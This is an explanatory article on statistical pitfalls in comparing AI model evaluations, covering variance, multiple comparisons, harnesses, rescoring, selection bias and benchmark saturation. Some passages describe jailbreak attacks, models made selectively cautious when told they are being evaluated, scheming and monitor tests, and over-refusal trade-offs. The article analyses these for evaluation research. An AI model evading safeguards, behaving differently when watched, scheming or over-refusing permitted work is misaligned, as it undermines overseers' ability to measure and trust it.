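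A score's variance therefore has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K answers to each question divides the second part by K but leaves the first unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two thirds. A developer must also average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because ten answers to each of 500 prompts are no more 5,000 independent items than ten translations of each would be.

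Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 and collecting one answer instead, because this changes the model's behaviour and can move the randomness into the differences between questions, where repetition can't reduce it. In safety testing, it can also hide occasional harmful replies. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt one time in ten, a run at temperature 0 will probably record a refusal, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

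### Many comparisons

At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in twenty between equally good systems will look significant. A developer who makes twenty independent comparisons of this kind has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Safety reports are prone to this problem because they list many categories for several models, and readers look for the categories whose scores changed.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), on detecting distorted thinking in written text, used it to compare three methods in pairs, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The filter's p-value of 0.004 would still be significant after correcting for 12 comparisons but not for 13, so the evidence would fall short if the developer had tried 13 filters against the safety training and reported only the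 best result.

Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false alarm, but with many comparisons it misses real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The developer ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. Every result up to that rank is declared significant. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applied this method to McNemar tests between many pairs of models. Most differences remained significant, except between models of similar size or from the same family.

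A ranking can place one model above another even when the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 20.1%, ahead of Gemini Flash with 18.4%. That is a lead of about five questions, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.243 before any correction.

### Small sets and rare failures

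The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent scores approach under the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many AI tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Correcting for clusters didn't make the method reliable on small sets.

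The normal approximation can give misleading margins of error when a category has few prompts. In OpenAI's 30-prompt category, o4-mini failed twice and scored 0.93. The formula gives an interval from 0.84 to 1.02, although no score can exceed 1. If o4-mini had passed every prompt, the formula would have given a standard error of zero, even though 30 prompts would still leave uncertainty about its true failure rate.

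Wilson's interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate rather than from the observed score. For o4-mini, it runs from 0.79 to 0.98. For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For paired comparisons on small sets, only the Bayesian method was reliable in their simulations.

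Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept the normal approximation for sets with thousands of independent items, and Miller wants at least 1,000. But many expensive modern tests contain only tens or hundreds of items, and developers often split larger ones into small categories. The alternatives to the approximation are hardly any more work, so it makes sense to use them for these small tests and categories.

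A mitigation that passes all 500 prompts in a safety test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of passing every prompt would be (1 − p)^500, which equals 5% when p is about 0.006. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a million similar requests would produce 6,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure.

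Differences between two very good mitigations are even harder to detect. If one fails on none of the 500 prompts and the other fails on five, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06, so the developer can't statistically distinguish a measured failure rate of 1% from one of zero.

### Noise at each stage of a safety test

These calculations account only for sampling error. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined other sources of error across the three stages of a typical jailbreak test and found that some were larger than sampling error.

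The first stage is the choice of prompts. Common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them, sometimes as few as 40. With 150 prompts and an attack that succeeds on half of them, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many of the prompts are also near-copies of each other. One set of 1,920 has 20 prompts that ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end.

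At the second stage, an attack algorithm tries to find wording that gets past the model's safeguards. Beyer and colleagues ran one such algorithm, GCG, against Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HarmBench prompts, changing only details that a careful researcher might set either way, such as the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible space character cut the success rate from 91% to 63%.

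In the last stage, grading, the researchers had two widely used grading models judge the same 5.3 million replies. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Attacks that make many attempts also benefit from the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, and those mistakes are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts per prompt will be counted as successful on 63% of prompts even if every reply is safe.

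Beyer and colleagues then re-examined a claim by OpenAI researchers that o1 improved on rival models in two ways, by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. They estimated the results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart:

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT, automatic grader) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
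| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT, human graders) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The first result no longer looks decisive when human graders replace the automatic one, which had marked many of Claude's safe replies as harmful. More prompts would not have fixed this, because a grader's bias doesn't average out. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the two public tests can't establish the claim, but they accept it because of OpenAI's larger internal tests.

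But their own calculation treats the results as unpaired, which is a weakness because both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If Claude also failed on all of o1's 18, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002. If they had no failures in common, it would be about 0.18. Without the item-by-item records, nobody can tell which of these is closer to the correct p-value.

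Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small sets use fewer resources and that 50 prompts are enough to show a very large effect. A well-chosen small set may also replace a larger one. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, with an average error below two points.

### Item response theory

Choosing a short test well requires knowing which items carry information. Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, estimates the properties of the items and the level of each test-taker together, from a table of who passed what. In the common two-parameter version, a model at level θ passes an item with this probability:

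P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability level at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises around that level. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5. The information an item provides is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing, so an item that every model passes provides almost no information.

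After each answer, an adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's level and uses this formula to pick the most informative next item. Because all the items lie on one scale, two models can answer different items and still get comparable results.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation between models, where a single "safety" factor explained 47%:

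- refusal strictness, which HarmBench and two similar tests measure in one direction and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests, in the other
- truthfulness
- contextual harm, which a set of health questions and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, measure

Their statistical criteria didn't all agree on three, and the researchers consider only "at least two" firmly established. Either way, averaging the eight scores would cancel out some real differences, because models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. This correlation, around −0.7 across 134 models, also suggests that stricter models tend to refuse more harmless requests, although Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such link in their smaller sample.

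About ten adaptively chosen items ranked models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full tests did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This reduced the amount of testing by 97–99%. Errors in the estimated scores were 18–34% smaller than with ten random items. This advantage shrank as more items were used, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

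Such short tests work well for sorting a varied group of models, but much less well for choosing between two similar mitigations. Even a fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness had a typical error of nearly five points, which is larger than the gap between the filter and the safety training. The item estimates also rest on few test-takers. Human exams may have thousands, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a parallel study, had only 29 models for the 11,435 items of one benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add statistical constraints to keep their estimates from depending too heavily on which models they included.

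The method can also reveal when a model's answers don't fit its apparent level, such as when it fails easy items and passes hard ones, even if its total is normal. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on all prompts or only on certain ones. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with uniform caution, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a stricter one. Comparing each model with its own earlier level caught most of the rest, and together the two checks detected 94–97%. The study didn't test models trained to evade such checks, which might be harder to catch.

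A similar comparison can show whether a company has changed the model behind an API, the interface through which outside software uses it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 items from each of 16 such services and, by matching them with earlier records, correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. One service's answers disagreed with those from two months before on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, although the model's name was the same and resampling would explain only 2.0%. The tester has to measure ordinary variation first, because repeated answers from the same service typically disagreed on 2.8% of items under one benchmark's grader and on 25% under another's.

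## When can scores of successive model versions be compared?

A statistical test can show that a difference between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't show that the change of model caused it. The items are only one part of an evaluation. The harness, the amount of reasoning the model is allowed, the company hosting it, the grader and the mix of items can all change between releases, and some of these changes can move a score by tens of points.

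### Harness and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day the model launched. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

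| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's best score by 37 points. Astra's score varies by 45 points with the effort setting in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are close to the maximum. A developer who tested two versions at different effort settings could therefore see a large change in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter.

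Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology site TNW, acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

OpenAI had complained about the harness five weeks before the launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's difficulty with the games to the software. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized messages instead of deleting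 them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output shrank to about a sixth.

OpenAI recommends that testers use these settings because its own products use them. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound if the aim is to measure how well the product works. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies fairly, and believes that a truly general intelligence should succeed with a minimal one. It now plans to publish both results. Either harness can track progress between versions, provided both versions are tested with it.

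Harnesses also affect scores on coding tests. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair 500 real faults in public software projects, using agent software (often called a scaffold) that supplies its tools and instructions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, reports that changing only this software changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking; The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points. Tailoring the software to each model shows more of its ability, but Epoch AI warns that it can also encourage tuning against the test. Simpler tests are less sensitive to the setup. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the average score of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures,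 a difference that chance could explain.

A comparison can mix scores from different effort settings without readers noticing. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement, raising Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, citing *Fortune*, the higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell with Sol, and the company is considering whether to restore the original figure. The higher score is closer to what the model can do, but customers get the performance measured by the lower one.

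### The company that runs the model

Outside testers often reach an open-weight model through a hosting company, and the model's score can depend on the host. Epoch AI tested several models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on two services and below 40% on two others, according to The Decoder's reading of the published chart. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. Amazon's service never received the correct effort setting from the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three effort levels.

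Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do, so ordinary published scores should vary less. But hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. In its first weeks, when most people test it, a new version could appear worse than the previous one just because hosts haven't yet fixed their bugs.

### Graders and scoring rules

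Two months after GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI began correcting HealthBench scores for the advantage of longer answers. It ran several models at different wordiness settings and estimated how much length alone adds to a score. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a matching bonus.

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Gain |
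|---|---|---|---|
| Before length adjustment | 47.9 | 50.9 | 3.0 |
| After length adjustment | 49.6 | 51.4 | 1.8 |

The answers are the same in both rows, but the new rule removes two fifths of the gain. Applied to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rule would turn a drop of less than a point into one of about 4.5 points, from about 59.3 to 54.8. This estimate is rough because OpenAI also updated its implementation of HealthBench between the two cards. OpenAI recognises that the penalty may be too harsh on answers whose extra length is useful.

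A developer who has kept an old model's answers can apply a new scoring rule to them without running the model again. Rescoring doesn't help when a new model changes how the grading works. OpenAI believes roughly this happened in Anti-Scheming and Memory, the two monitoring tests it dropped after GPT-5.4.

In Anti-Scheming, the monitor gave overly broad warnings, but it also passed some cases that the grader counted as failures, in which the model attempted misconduct and then admitted it. The Memory test gives the model a hint and checks whether the hint affects its answer. GPT-5.4 often mentioned the hint in its reasoning and appeared to use it, so the monitor flagged it. The grader detected no effect on the final answer and marked the monitor wrong.

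A model that discusses hints openly but is only slightly swayed by them would therefore score lower, even if its reasoning were easy to read. This makes the comparison with GPT-5 unreliable, and OpenAI had good reason to stop reporting the tests until it repairs them. But OpenAI also concedes that GPT-5.4 may overstate in its reasoning how much it relies on the hint. In that case, the reasoning would be a poorer guide to what the model does, which a monitoring test should detect. Running both models on the repaired tests would help show whether GPT-5.4's reasoning is a poorer guide than GPT-5's.

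### Changing the items or the formula

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, summarises each model by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, it enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. It then tested 14 of its 33 models again. METR (2026) gives these horizons in minutes:

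| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would suggest that Opus could handle tasks 2.3 times as long as GPT-5 could. When both are measured on the new suite, the ratio is 1.5. All these estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

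METR had also switched testing software at the same time, so it ran some models in both the old and new software to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in the old software and 270 in the new, so the switch can't explain its rise. On the new tasks, three other models got nearly the same horizons in both. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The revision also made progress look faster, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

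The formula that turns results into a score matters as well. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, even though no model was rerun.

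Even with the corrected curve, a new version that stopped making careless mistakes, and was otherwise the same, could appear to have got worse. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR replaced all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which kept it higher for long tasks. Without them, a steeper curve fitted better and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

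A few tasks can have a similar influence. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours, while most models' horizons change by only 5–10%. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

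Smaller edits are easy to miss. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories, which breaks the series, and renamed "violence" as "gore", which changes only the label. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some problems wouldn't run on their systems. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. That could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but the likely effect is much smaller, and for GPT-5 Mini it would be about 0.1 points.

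### Running the older model again

When test conditions change, the simplest remedy is to retest the older model under the new conditions. OpenAI does this in its system cards, so an older model's score there may differ from the one published when the model launched. Retesting also allows a paired test. GPT-5.5 Instant's scores differed significantly from GPT-5.3 Instant's in only two of eight categories of harmful content, falling from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. The score for hate also fell, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not find that drop statistically significant.

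OpenAI compares new models with the latest version of each older model, which may not be the version it launched. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace the model people use today. It is less suited to showing how much safety has improved since last year, because an update may already have made the older model safer or less safe. A developer who wants to track changes over time also needs to keep the launch version available.

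Epoch AI faced the same problem in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified and scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models, gave the benchmark a new version number, and now shows only results from the new version on its default graph. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, checked its own harness for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, before relying on it. The harness reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This match is good evidence that the harness doesn't handicap GPT-5.4, but it might still handicap other models.

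Sometimes the older model is no longer available. METR retested few of the models it had tested earlier on its new suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Others would have needed major changes to the software or were too weak to affect the trend. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new series.

### Linking different tests

A more systematic way to link two tests is to use models that have taken both. Suppose Model A passes 88% of an old test and 50% of a new one, while Model B has taken only the new test and passes 73%. Item response theory can treat each test as a single item. If both tests distinguish equally sharply between strong and weak models (a = 1), A's level is two units above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's difficulty. B's level is one unit above A's and therefore three units above the old test's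 difficulty, so B should pass about 95% of the old test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks, and the index gives scores for 264 models. Epoch fits the same formula, choosing each model's capability level and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to match the published scores as closely as possible. The levels of two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared, provided a chain of other models connects their tests. Epoch enters the old and revised versions of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, as separate benchmarks, so the old version can still provide information without its scores being treated as equivalent to the new ones.

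Linking doesn't correct for differences in testing conditions. If newer models tend to be tested in better harnesses, the index will count the gain from the harness as capability. Linking also assumes that one number describes a model reasonably well, which is easier to defend for capability than for safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across 48 usable benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same kind of capability ranked models fairly consistently, but those for the same kind of safety often did not, and some correlations for refusal and bias were negative. A safety index built by linking could therefore rise or fall depending on which tests happened to be run on the latest models.

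### Sets built from past failures

A set can favour newer models even if the developer keeps every condition fixed. Building a set from existing models' failures, as OpenAI did with its Production Benchmarks, is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it tends to select items that the older models failed partly by chance.

Imagine a model that has answered 10,000 prompts. It fails 2% of the time on 90% of them and half the time on the other 10%. The developer keeps every prompt on which the model failed once, then runs the same model again:

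| Type of prompt | Number | Chance of failure | Prompts kept | Passed on second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 176 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6.8% | 680 | 426 (63%) |

The unchanged model's score has risen from 0% to about 63%. This is regression to the mean, which occurs here because many of the original failures happened by chance and don't recur. A developer who used the original failures as the baseline would measure an improvement of about 63 points even though the model hadn't improved.

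If a second model also fails on 6.8% of all prompts, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's, then the 680 prompts are an ordinary sample for it and it passes about 93% of them. The two models are equally good, yet the second scores 30 points higher on this set. Rerunning the first model removes the false improvement from 0% to 63% but not this gap. Keeping only the prompts that the first model fails twice in a row would widen the gap, because the first model would then pass only about 51% and the second would still pass 93%.

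Real successors usually share data and training methods with their predecessors, so their weaknesses overlap and the bias should be smaller than in this example. A developer can reduce it further by collecting failures from both models in the same way. The two models would then get equal scores on average if they were equally good, although a third model might still have an advantage.

This kind of selection would normally favor the newer model, so it is unlikely to explain the fall in GPT-5.5 Instant's gore score. A rise in score is weaker evidence of a real change. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, but those conversations were chosen because earlier models had failed on them. The newer model also did significantly better on a set of typical conversations with many factual claims, which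 is better evidence of improvement.

OpenAI's tests on ordinary traffic don't select conversations because a model failed in them. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took a broad sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 and had the new model rewrite only the last reply. This still differs slightly from real use, because the earlier replies come from the older model and users might have responded differently to the new one.

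### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), seemed to confirm it. The researchers gave the same questions to the March and June versions of the model and reported that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%.

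Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they also tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost nothing prime. Because the original test contained only primes, the March version had appeared very accurate and the June version much worse. They concluded that neither version was any good at the task.

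Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to the study's programming test. The share of GPT-4's answers that would run directly had dropped from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test ran the whole answer, including the marks, and didn't check whether the code solved the problem. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, but accepted that a change in behaviour can do real damage. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have found its product broken in June, even if the code itself had improved.

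Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the number test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on the balanced set, so the June result is consistent with that behavior, but the March result is not. The balanced test supports a real decline on this narrow task, though a much smaller one than the headline figures suggested.

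A lopsided metric can cause the same mistake on a fairly balanced set. In the safety benchmark R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% are unsafe. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of unsafe records the model catches, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could at least partly tell the two kinds of record apart. A new version could therefore climb the ranking just by labeling more records unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer only 0.5.

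### Safety or general capability?

Even a genuine rise in a safety score may have nothing to do with safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that, across dozens of models, many safety benchmark scores rose closely with general capabilities, such as broad knowledge and reasoning, and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore make a model larger and present the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The paper proposes defining safety research by goals that can be separated empirically from general progress in capability.

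Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, can also reflect reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Benchmarks for ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were also more closely related to capability tests than to one another. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

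Refusal and over-refusal were clear exceptions to this pattern in the same study, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, gives separate scores for capability and harm, with a higher harm score meaning a safer model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the harm score by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the capability score by 0.61 and the harm score by only 0.11.

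How closely a test's scores track general knowledge can also depend on how the test is scored. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' results on R-Judge with their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, had a rank correlation of only 0.16. The specificity correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested, so a correlation based on a handful of models is not very reliable. In another comparison, more knowledgeable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models).

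Some safety scores measure more than general knowledge. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, though the plausible range was wide (0.17 to 0.97) because they tested only 19 models. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the correlation supports a claim about that behaviour, not about safety in general.

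Requiring safety scores to be completely separate from capability may also be a mistake. Yu and colleagues argue that safety tests concern a model's potential to cause harm, which depends on what the model can do. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, so it could help somebody design a weapon when GPT-2 could not. Greater capability can also reduce harm. A model that recognises a dangerous drug interaction because it knows more medicine is safer for its users, even though the developer can't credit the improvement to a safety measure.

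Correlations across many models can only suggest how much of a rise in a safety score to expect from capability gains. Suppose that in a developer's earlier models, every 10-point gain in capability came with a 4-point gain on a safety test. If a new version gains 10 points in capability and 5 in safety, only one point is left to attribute to its new safety training, and with few earlier models to go by, that point could easily be noise. The new training may also have added much more, with something else in the update offsetting the gain. Only a comparison of the new version with and without that training can show how much the training contributed.

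## What happens when models score near the maximum?

Comparing versions also requires a test on which the better version can still score higher. In February 2026, Anthropic compared five leading models on the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer with technical problems. All five scored between 98.0% and 99.3%. It is hard to tell from such close scores which model is best, and even a later model with a perfect score would beat the leader by only 0.7 points.

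### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. In Anthropic's comparison, the three best scores on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, were between 59.5% and 62.3%. If chance explains those differences, MCP-Atlas had stagnated, because the models still failed more than a third of the tasks. Better models can still raise the top score substantially on a stagnated benchmark, but hardly at all on a saturated one.

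This definition doesn't use human performance, because models that outscore humans can still differ measurably from one another, and reliable human scores often don't exist.

To measure saturation, the researchers take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by a standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/√([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

S = e^(−R²)

The standard error uses the usual formula for two unpaired scores, but with √n in place of the number of items, n. The index S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

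Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 93%. If the formula uses the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, as the sample size, the standard error is about 6 points, R is 0.34 and S is 0.89. If it uses the full 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.06 points, R is 1.88 and S is about 0.03. The same scores therefore count as highly saturated or hardly saturated, depending on the sample size in the formula.

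Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the item count as a practical compromise rather than a statistical result, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would rarely appear saturated.

Under this compromise, a benchmark can count as saturated on the index even when its top models clearly differ. Scores of 95% and 91.5% on 1,000 items are about 3.1 ordinary standard errors apart, a gap that would rarely arise by chance, yet S is 0.73. To check how much their choice matters, the researchers recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks in their study using two alternatives. The second column below shows the result of each choice for the example of 95% and 93%.

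| Sample size in the formula | S in the example | Rank correlation with the √n version | Benchmarks in the same band as with √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the size of the set) | 0.996 | 0.88 | 14 of 60 |
| √n | 0.89 | – | – |
| n | 0.03 | 0.92 | 11 of 60 |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, and the researchers report that most of those that changed band moved to a neighbouring one. But a larger sample size can only lower the index, so the other 49 benchmarks must all have dropped at least one band when the formula used n. The index is reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on the formula.

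The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. If the first and fifth models scored 51% and 49% on 1,000 items, S would be 0.98, higher than if they scored 95% and 93%. The researchers acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, so readers also have to look at the scores.

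### Sixty benchmarks

The researchers began with 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports from major AI developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

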